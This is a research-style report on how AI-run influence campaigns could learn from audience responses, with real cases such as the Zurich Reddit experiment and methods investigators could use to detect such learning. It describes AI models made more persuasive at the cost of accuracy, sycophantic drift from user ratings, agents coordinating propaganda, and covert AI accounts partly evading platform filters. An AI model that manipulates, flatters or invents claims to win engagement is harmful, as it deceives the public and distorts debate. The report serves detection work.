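# Detecting AI persuasion campaigns that learn from live audiences

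## How a persuasion campaign learns from its audience, and who can see it

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift what people think or do while hiding who is behind it or how it works. Governments, political parties and firms for hire have run such operations on social media for well over a decade, mostly with human operators and simple automated accounts. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote that the company had taken down more than 50 networks in the previous year.

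Platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or whether they are connected. Under Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, the label applies only to sophisticated cases, where false identities are central and the operators work to escape detection or to look genuine. An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, but Meta has dropped that condition. Meta applies the rule regardless of content or ideology, so a network can break it without posting anything false.

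A language model is a program that takes in text, assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Its output depends on the prompt (the instructions and context that someone supplies) and on its weights (the billions of numbers that developers set during training). Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights for a narrower purpose, for instance on data about which messages worked. A campaign's reward signal is the measured response it tries to raise, such as likes, replies, clicks or stated changes of mind.

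With such a model, an operator can produce far more versions of a message than any team of writers could, which makes it worthwhile to check which versions work and write the next ones accordingly. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that, among other things, adapts in real time to engagement and human responses. They project that swarms with enough feedback may run millions of tiny experiments and spread the winning versions at machine speed.

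### The feedback loop

The operator has a model write several variants of a message that differ in a chosen feature, such as framing or tone. The campaign's accounts post them, and a person or script records how people respond. The operator then changes how the messages are produced so that the next batch leans toward what worked, and repeats the cycle.

In a hypothetical campaign, 200 accounts post a total of 1,000 replies a day under other people's posts about a local dispute. Each reply appeals to either household cost or fairness. The cost framing draws a favourable answer 4% of the time, and the fairness framing 5%. The operator doesn't know these rates at the start and uses the two framings equally often.

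Lawful businesses already run complete loops of this kind. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes one at the company behind the coding assistant Cursor. The company serves a model to its users, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, checks that the new version is no worse on a set of tests, and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interaction.

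An influence operation involves much more than the learning loop. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of whole campaigns, divides the work into ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, with adaptation ninth. Real operators don't have to follow that order, but if they do, an investigator who catches a campaign early may find no learning because none has happened yet.

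### Four kinds of update

The simplest way to update a campaign needs no machine learning. A person reads the responses, decides, say, that arguments about fairness work better than arguments about cost, and edits the prompt. A few dozen responses and a spreadsheet are enough to start, though anyone judging from so few will often mistake noise for a real difference. Software can do the same job by pasting the record of past responses into the prompt. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of messages meant to encourage healthy behaviour, one system gave the model a participant's whole history, about five or six messages with their ratings, and let it use that history to write the next message. This method doesn't change the model's weights, so the system loses whatever it had learned if the operator clears the history.

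An operator can also train a second model to score drafts, then have software send the best one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scorer trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one with the highest score. Applied to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), the method raised the persuasive effect from about 6 percentage points to about 9. It requires tens of thousands of scored responses and an engineer who can train the scorer. The scorer also has to be retrained, or it will keep selecting for the tastes of a past audience.

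In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, also passed the scores back to the model that wrote the texts. The model wrote five versions of an advertising text, a scorer trained on earlier experiments ranked them, and the model then received the ranked list and wrote five more. One such round helped, but further rounds did worse when an independent scorer judged the results. In a trial on real recipients, the text that the scorer had ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and the winner was one it had ranked 19th. If scorers are that unreliable, an operator who wants to know what works has to try many versions on real people, and some of those trials happen in public.

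A bandit algorithm handles such trials by shifting traffic toward the variants that are doing better while still trying the others. In Thompson sampling, a common bandit algorithm, the software keeps a probability distribution over each variant's true success rate. If all rates are considered equally likely at the start, the distribution after s successes in n tries is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), which is centered near s/n and narrows as n grows. Each variant then gets a share of the next batch equal to the probability that it is the best. Lee and colleagues used this method to send 50 variants of a promotional email to 5.1 million recipients in three batches, with the first split evenly. The best AI-refined version got 45.1% more opens than the best human one.

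In simulations built on the same results, around 10,000 impressions, far fewer than the experiment used, were usually enough to find a version that beat the best human text. Splitting impressions evenly among the versions found one about as reliably as the bandit did, but the bandit showed weak versions to fewer people. Running such experiments takes only modest skill, since Meta publishes its own software for them.

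A bandit can also choose only the type of message and leave the wording to a language model. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes such a system and notes that the options are then no longer a fixed set, because every message is a new text. An observer who searches for repeated wording would find none, even if the bandit is choosing between only two types.

The deepest kind of update changes the model's weights, commonly in one of three ways. The simplest is to train the model to imitate winning messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write two messages for each product, election candidate or news event. Twenty simulated audience members chose between the two, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the majority's choices. They minimised the average of −log π(m | a), where π(m | a) is the probability that the model gives to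 the winning message m when its brief is a. They used 1,024 training items per task and open-weight models of about 8 billion weights, and trained only a small add-on to each model. One competent engineer could do this on rented hardware. The gains may be slight, though. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of their most persuasive dialogues and found no significant improvement.

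Preference training uses the losers too. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, collected pairs of Facebook ads that were identical except for the text, and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred. They then fitted a reward model, a scorer r, so that the probability of text A beating text B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). They had about 7 million pairs, and each text had at least 2,000 impressions. Even so, the scorer ordered only about 57% of unseen pairs correctly, where a coin would get 50%. (A trainer can also skip the scorer and adjust the writing model on the pairs directly, making preferred texts more probable relative to rejected ones.)

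In reinforcement learning, the model writes text, the scorer rates it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. Jiang and colleagues subtracted penalties from the score for length and for straying from the original model. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the resulting model raised click rates by 6.7% over a model that only imitated good ads, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The scorer was barely better than chance, but that was enough given the volume of data. However, they trained the model in a single round on old data and did not repeatedly update it from new responses. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) tested how well people spot social bots that run on reinforcement learning.

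Based on these figures, a campaign with 1,000 replies a day is unlikely to build a reward model from its own responses the way Meta did. Prompt edits, a bandit algorithm or light fine-tuning on its most successful messages would suit its resources much better. A state agency or a large contractor with years of logs could do more.

### What the campaign counts as success

An operator wants people to change their minds, vote or stay at home, but can count mostly likes, replies and clicks. Advertisers have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases, the real goal, are too rare to give a steady signal. Lee and colleagues reported engagement but not conversions, which are noisier and arrive later.

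Hackenburg and colleagues are an exception. They could reward actual changes of opinion because their participants, nearly 77,000 British adults across three experiments, rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to the model. A covert campaign has no such ratings unless it builds its own questionnaire. Several steps lie between a message and its effect, and Olejnik and colleagues record each one separately in their simulation: a post may never become visible to anyone, a visible post may go unread, and a reader may not change their mind. A campaign could therefore become very good at collecting replies without persuading anyone. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether they move public opinion.

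Training on a proxy also has side effects. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down and given too much weight to short-term feedback. Jackson and colleagues found a different side effect in a coding model. They had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so those examples never earned a negative reward. After training, the model issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

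The proxy helps investigators in some ways. If a campaign is learning, its messages should change in response to the quantity the operator counts, whether or not anyone's beliefs change, so investigators can test for learning without measuring beliefs. The hard part is working out which quantity the operator counts and where the operator gets it.

When the reward is public, such as likes, replies or reposts, an outsider can count roughly what the operator counts and test whether the messages change in response. Private rewards include clicks on links, answers in direct messages and time spent watching a video. The platform holds many of these records, and an outsider has almost none. Off-platform rewards can come from a survey panel, sign-ups on the operator's own website, or a simulated audience like El and Zou's. In one check with human judges, their sales model, trained on simulated customers,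 won 520 of 925 comparisons against the untrained version, so training on a simulated audience can carry over to people. A campaign tuned on off-platform rewards changes its wording with no visible cause, and someone who tests only against public likes would wrongly conclude that it isn't adapting.

### Three observers

Outside researchers, such as academics, journalists and civil-society groups, work from public data. Olejnik and colleagues describe their data as restricted and fragmented, and say that some important signals become clear only after a campaign ends. The platform's operator also has telemetry, or records of how people use the service, including logins, devices, network addresses and timing.

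Unlike the other two, the company that runs the language model can see the operator's prompts and discarded drafts. In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, that the company had banned. One had produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. In October OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank.

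| Evidence | Outside researcher | Platform | AI developer, if the operator uses its service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Yes, within access limits; deleted posts are often missing | Yes | Only text that its model wrote |
| Likes and replies | Mostly totals | Yes, with times and accounts | Only if the operator feeds them in |
| Number of people who saw a post | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Link clicks, direct messages | No | Largely, apart from encrypted content | Only if the operator feeds them in |
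| Logins, devices, network addresses | No | For the social media accounts | For the accounts that use the model |
| Prompts and discarded drafts | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning data | No | No | Only for training on its service |
| Surveys and sign-ups elsewhere | No | No | Only if the operator feeds them in |

A developer can't see a campaign when the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines. *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (Jerusalem Post, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found groups in China, Iran and Israel running thousands of bots on open-source AI. Operators who want to train a model's weights have a particular reason to choose open models, because developers of closed models often don't let customers fine-tune them. Some closed models can be fine-tuned, though. Hackenburg and colleagues built their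 scorer from one, GPT-4o, and an operator who did the same would leave the training data with the developer.

### Three separate claims

An investigator looking at the 200 accounts might claim that one operator runs them, that a language model writes their replies, or that the campaign is learning. Each claim needs its own evidence, though the three are easy to confuse.

To identify coordination, investigators usually look for activity so similar across accounts that independent users would be unlikely to produce it, as Schroeder and colleagues explain. Genuine grassroots movements also post in bursts and share slogans, so even a claim of coordination needs care. Coordination also doesn't show whether AI wrote the posts, since paid staff ran coordinated networks long before language models could write a plausible reply.

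AI-written text is poor evidence of a campaign because ordinary people use the same tools on their own posts. In the experiments in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models carried out the kinds of requests these users make, such as making a post more engaging or polished while keeping its author's meaning. AI-written text is also hard to identify. Olejnik and colleagues think style alone may no longer distinguish it from a person's writing in many ordinary settings.

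Whether a messaging system learns from its audience is separate from whether AI writes its messages. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* describes systems with only one of these features. One was a bandit that learned from all participants' ratings but sent only fixed texts written by psychologists. Another used a language model to personalise every message but didn't learn, because it handled each interaction from scratch. An influence operation could use either design.

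A campaign can also change without learning. Its messages may shift because the news has moved on, a client has sent new orders, or the developer has replaced the underlying model. In a campaign that learns, the audience's responses cause the change, so different responses would have led to different later messages. Suppose the fairness framing grows from half of the 1,000 daily replies to most of them. A working feedback loop would produce that, but so would a client who had tired of the cost argument. The investigator has to find out whether the cost framing would have grown instead if it had been the one that drew 5%.

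## What real campaigns have been shown to do

In the best-documented covert cases, there is no public record of an operator changing later messages because of how a live audience had responded to earlier ones. Some operators tried several kinds of message, and most could easily have counted the responses. The case that came closest to a complete feedback loop was an academic experiment, which also left the best records.

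### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling the members or the moderators.

Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the treatment. For the generic version, the models were given only the post. For the personalised version, the writing model was also given another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. For the "community aligned" version, the researchers used GPT-4o, fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment began.

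The team's software randomly assigned each post to one version and produced 16 draft replies. A model then compared the drafts in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the winning draft was posted after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The researchers estimated that the personalised replies did better than 99% of individual users.

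The comparison with humans has weak points. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's measured success rate would be too high. The software also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, so the AI may have faced an easier set of posts than the humans did. Alpert and Adams (2025) add in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* that some of the posters might have been bots. The accounts had made 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas by the end, according to *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, Administrata's repost of an article by the news site 404 Media. That is one delta for every 13 comments, much lower than the rate reported in the draft for the best versions of the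 AI, though the total includes comments that the draft's analysis left out.

The experiment had variants and a measured response, but the draft paper describes no step that feeds the new deltas back into the system. All the fine-tuning data came from posts older than the experiment. Such training can make a campaign more persuasive from its first day, but it isn't a live loop, because a different audience reaction in January would not have changed what the model wrote in February. The audience also had no say in which of the 16 drafts was posted, because a model made that choice.

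The published numbers fit this reading, because the draft's margins of error are about as wide as they would be if the 478 posts had been split evenly, with about 160 for each version. A bandit algorithm would have assigned fewer posts to the community-aligned version once that version began to earn half as many deltas as the other two.

That version's poor results also suggest that training on successful messages may not always help. But the other two versions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the difference could come from the choice of models as well as from the fine-tuning.

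The forum's moderators report in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers switched during the experiment from the "values based arguments" that the university's ethics commission had authorised to personalised and fine-tuned ones. The moderators objected to the lack of ethics review and gave no reason for the change. If the researchers switched because the first approach was earning few deltas, they adapted to audience feedback once, by hand. But they may have switched for a reason unrelated to the audience, such as wanting to run a more interesting study.

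Outsiders can't settle much of this from the comments alone. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments from a public archive that doesn't record which model or version wrote each one. They used a language model to label the comments and found that 93% disagreed with or corrected the poster, 75% appealed to outside sources and 65% claimed first-hand experience. In earlier samples of human counter-arguments from the same forum, most comments made no claim to authority. A difference that large might help someone identify the accounts. But these percentages are averages over four months, so they can't show whether the comments changed during that time, as they would if the campaign was learning.

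### Who caught the accounts

The researchers said that Reddit's automated spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of their 34 accounts, hiding the accounts' posts from other users without telling the account owner, according to Administrata. The moderators learned about the other 13 only because the researchers wrote to them in March 2025. The moderators told the forum's members in late April. Reddit then banned every account it could connect to the experiment, and its chief legal officer said the company had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

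The same officer said Reddit hadn't known about the experiment until it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. So the filters removed well over half the accounts without anyone at the company recognising that they belonged to one project. Catching accounts as spam is much easier than finding the campaign behind them.

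It isn't clear how early the filters acted. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, recalled in Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* that Reddit had stopped the other accounts before they made it onto the site. But Jaidka and Ahmed's archive contains comments from 33 accounts, so at least 20 of the 21 shadowbanned accounts must have written comments, even if few people saw them.

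Alpert and Adams can't tell whether the remaining 13 survived because Reddit's detection failed or because the company chose not to act. Some likely reasons are that a person checked the experiment's comments, the posting times varied, and it produced only about 15 comments a day on a forum that, by MacGregor's estimate, gets tens of thousands.

The draft says that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but at least one user was suspicious. Before becoming a moderator, MacGregor noticed one of the accounts and concluded that it was a bot, probably part of a foreign government's campaign. But its comments didn't make sense as foreign propaganda, and MacGregor never reported it. A report might not have helped, since the moderators were already struggling with the number of complaints.

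### GoLaxy's leaked documents

In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). The documents indicate that GoLaxy has worked with senior figures in China's intelligence services, ruling party and military, although nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it. The researchers say GoLaxy has run influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan and spreads content through a system called GoPro. DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that the company had also built profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

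These findings about whom the company works with and whom it watches are serious, but they are weak evidence of learning. An operator can use a profile to tailor the first message to a person, then keep using it for years without recording any responses. The American profiles don't show that GoLaxy sent those people anything.

Claims of "real-time adaptation" in a company's papers need particular care, because firms also write documents to win clients and because the phrase has two meanings. It can mean that a chatbot takes account of the last message it received, as every chatbot does, or that a feedback loop runs across the whole audience. To establish that GoLaxy had such a loop, an investigator would want a log of which messages went out, the responses to each, and a dated change in the messages that followed. Without those records, the only evidence for the loop is the company's own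 claim.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

The most recent detailed cases come from a New York Times investigation published on 18 September 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). It reported that operators had built agents (programs that use a model to operate software and complete tasks on their own) from Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. The officials and others who knew about the campaigns also called them crude.

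The officials and researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups, and two others to private companies in Israel. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the article, gives the most detail on the Iranian campaign. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, shared popular memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers between them. The operators could presumably see their follower counts and the likes on each post, but it is unknown whether they used this information.

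One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, which former employees of the spyware company NSO Group founded in Tel Aviv in 2023. According to a US security official, its agents ran thousands of accounts that joined discussions of Israel's national elections and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. This could have been an A/B test of the two positions, but an operator could also post on both sides to inflame an argument or to make the accounts look like a varied crowd. An investigator would need some sign that the operator compared the two positions before calling it a test.

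IntelEye denies that it runs influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the firm had been doing defensive research on how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, The Jerusalem Post reports. Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and handed them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agents left comments to boost engagement but weren't very successful. This suggests that someone at the firm checked the results, but not that the agents learned from them.

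Meta came closest to describing adaptation when it said in an August 2026 report that AI was now part of automated systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". The company identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI but, according to the Times, gave no details. "Adapt" could mean changing content in response to readers, but it could equally mean translating a post or rewriting it for another platform.

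The Times investigation relies heavily on officials who weren't authorised to speak publicly, so outsiders can't check most of it. If the officials are right, AI agents can now do the laborious parts of an influence operation. That fits with the security firm Recorded Future (2026), which judges that AI has very likely sped up what Iran could already do, including influence operations, rather than giving it new abilities.

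### The forecast and the record so far

Schroeder and colleagues published their forecast of "millions of micro-A/B tests" in *Science* in January 2026, months before the Times investigation. They also wrote that agents trained by reinforcement learning could run thousands of experiments an hour while inferring how people intend to vote. Both statements are projections, which the article separates from documented trends. The article contrasts these projected campaigns with the Russian campaign on Twitter around the 2016 US election, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human staff made that campaign costly and slow to revise, and that AI can remove those limits.

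A complete loop exists in simulation. TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* describes runs of IO Factory, the simulated campaign introduced earlier, in which an AI campaign manager tracked who had come across its material, measured progress towards a set goal and used the measurements in later decisions. Because the whole operation took place on an artificial platform, it demonstrates that the software can complete the loop, but not whether real people would give it a clear enough signal.

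| Case | Variants | Measured responses | Later messages changed because of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment | Three versions, assigned at random | Deltas | No sign of it; the fine-tuning used older comments |
| GoLaxy | Profiles of targets, but no known comparison of messages | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Iranian agent campaign | No known comparison | Followers and likes were available; use unknown | No public evidence |
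| IntelEye | Posts for and against Netanyahu, but no known comparison | The firm judged the results poor | No public evidence |
| IO Factory | Yes | Yes, from simulated users | Yes, in simulation |

Audience feedback probably limits the operator more than the software does. In the hypothetical campaign with 1,000 replies a day, the cost framing succeeds 4% of the time and the fairness framing 5%. The operator needs about 6,700 replies with each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, which is roughly two weeks of the campaign's entire output. Running a thousand such experiments an hour would take more than 13 million replies an hour.

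The forecast looks more plausible if the differences are larger. If the fairness framing succeeded 8% of the time, the test would need only about 550 replies with each framing, and the campaign could finish it in little more than a day. Operators can also count views or clicks, which are more plentiful than favourable replies, and a bandit algorithm can act on weak evidence and correct itself later. Small campaigns can therefore learn about big differences fairly quickly, but millions of reliable tests would require an enormous audience.

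Learning from actual changes of opinion would be harder still. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some participants spent eight weeks using a chatbot instructed to argue covertly against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. To detect the covert effect in a simple comparison of two groups, an operator would have to survey about 13,600 people in each group, compared with about 120 to detect the open effect equally reliably. The experiment tested one chatbot on one topic, not a network of fake accounts, but it helps explain why a covert operator would count likes instead of measuring changes of opinion.

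None of this proves that learning campaigns don't exist. Investigators probably catch clumsier campaigns than the ones they miss, and an operator who runs tests has no reason to publish them. Some US officials told the Times before the November 2026 midterm elections that they feared similar operations against American voters, but that fear shouldn't count as an observed case. Still, the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there are none, because detection is so patchy. The Zurich experiment ran for four months on one of Reddit's busiest forums and became public because the researchers wrote to the moderators.

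## How messages change when a model is trained to persuade

There is no documented case of a covert campaign learning from a live audience, so the best guide to what such learning would look like comes from laboratory experiments and commercial chatbots. Researchers and companies have trained models on audience responses and compared the messages before and after training. Their results suggest which measurable features of a campaign's messages or conduct an investigator should track for drift, or change over time.

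Some features of messages change because the audience rewards them. If readers like posts that contain statistics, a campaign that learns will post more statistics. Other features change as side effects. As the total number of statistics grows, the campaign may also post more wrong ones, even though the operator never asked for them. A rewarded feature is better evidence of learning because it should become rarer again if the audience stops responding to it, while a side effect can have many other causes.

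### More of whatever the audience rewards

Users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart on about one in every 1,000 replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a scorer on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version received 28% more.

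The most visible change the researchers found in the replies was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When training gave too much weight to hearts, the model also began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly. An investigator would have struggled to predict that phrase, but could find it afterwards by looking for stock phrases that become more common across a campaign's accounts.

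When a model is rewarded for changing people's opinions, its messages tend to include more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues had each participant discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. They also randomly gave each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or supply evidence.

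The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points, and an instruction to appeal to moral values moved them less than that. Across the eight instructions, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim.

The researchers used a scorer to choose among drafts from two Llama models, which made the models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. This also added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation, although they had trained the scorer only to predict changes of opinion. Fine-tuning made the models just 0.26 points more persuasive.

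Campaigns that start with a strong model may drift less. On leading commercial models, the scorer added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because those models' drafts are more alike and give the scorer less to choose from. Such models are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including elite debaters, four of them world champions. A campaign that uses such a model may make dense, factual arguments from its first day, so it could be learning even if the number of claims in its messages stays the same.

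El and Zou trained models on responses closer to those a covert campaign can observe, such as which of two posts a simulated user would like. One method trained the model only on the winning messages, and a second also taught it to predict the audience's written comments. In the election task, the trained versions of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B won 52.4% to 54.9% of contests against the untrained versions.

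The trained models also used more populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken". The share of campaign statements containing it rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen, and from 23% to between 24% and 25% for Llama. GPT-4o labelled the statements, and human reviewers agreed with it on 18 of the 20 they sampled. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, the relative increase was larger, at 14% to 25%, which makes this one of their more robust results. El and Zou count populism among the harms of training, but the simulated voters may well have been rewarding it. The experiment doesn't show whether they were, because the researchers didn't compare statements that were identical apart from the populist phrases.

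### Copying posts that worked

A network of agents can also learn from its own results without changes to the models' weights. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network in which 10 agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag, and 40 others played ordinary users. In the first setting, the promoting agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review engagement figures and vote on a plan. The researchers ran each setting three times, for 50 rounds each time.

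Agents that knew who their teammates were began to reuse messages that had worked. One said it was "repeating a similar message that has already gained some engagement". In the planning meetings, agents repeatedly recommended boosting the posts that had done best. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the team later ran the simulation with 500 agents and found consistent results.

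The researchers measured how similar the promoting agents' posts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.89 for agents that knew only their goal, 0.90 for those that also knew their teammates, and 0.91 for those that also planned together. Ordinary users scored about 0.62. The overlap in the posts that agents reshared rose more clearly across the same three groups, from 0.28 to 0.31 to 0.35, compared with 0.11 for ordinary users.

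Most of that similarity can't come from deliberate teamwork, because agents that didn't know they had teammates already scored 0.89. A shared goal and similar instructions were enough to produce that score. High similarity is therefore a reason to suspect a common operator, but it is little help in judging whether the operator's system is learning.

Copying successful posts should leave a more specific trace over time. After a post does well, other accounts in the network publish versions of it, but they don't do this for posts that did badly. Orlando and colleagues don't report measuring this sequence. They compare averages between the three settings, and agents in all three could see how their earlier posts had done, so the figures don't isolate the effect of feedback. An investigator who finds the pattern in a real network would still have to allow for ordinary fans, who also copy popular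 posts.

### Accuracy tends to fall, with exceptions

Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from the conversations in their study. In a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, so an investigator could plausibly automate much of this checking. Of all the claims, 81% were accurate. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, the version published in *Science*) concludes that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate.

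Adding the scorer to the Llama models lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Instructions could lower it much more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages for all conversations were 5.6 claims and 16.0%.

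The false claims don't seem to have made the messages more persuasive. Telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information led it to make more inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims. Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues, which barely improved persuasion, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points. A campaign that learns by imitating its best messages could therefore become more accurate.

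El and Zou's results are also mixed. They told their models to stick to the facts, and counted a post as disinformation if it contained a number that wasn't in the source article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. Trained with the method that used written comments, Qwen won 57.5% of social media contests against its untrained version, and its disinformation rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama won 52.4%, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

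In the election task with the main simulated audience, disinformation rose for both models, from 5–6% of statements to 6–7%. With the second simulated audience, the average change was zero. Deceptive sales pitches became more common with both audiences but remained rare. With the main audience, Llama's rate rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, while the share of sales contests it won rose to 55.9%. The paper's abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation, which makes the trade-off look clearer than it is.

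Investigators would have to check many claims to detect changes this small. If 81% of a campaign's claims are accurate at first, an investigator needs about 5,100 claims from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.2-point fall at the 5% significance level. For the hypothetical campaign with 1,000 replies a day, that is about five days of replies from each period if every reply contains one claim. Detecting Qwen's jump from 1.7% to 4.8% would take only about 500 posts from each period. Both figures assume that the claims or posts are independent and that the fact-checker makes no mistakes, so real investigations would need more.

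### Flattery, sometimes for only a few people

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a real case of a model drifting in response to live users, though their feedback was only one cause. OpenAI had added users' ratings as a reward signal and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The flattery was a side effect that OpenAI did not want, even though some users were rewarding it.

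OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for flattery. An investigator who tracks a fixed list of features could miss drift in the same way, so it also helps to read samples of a campaign's messages from different dates.

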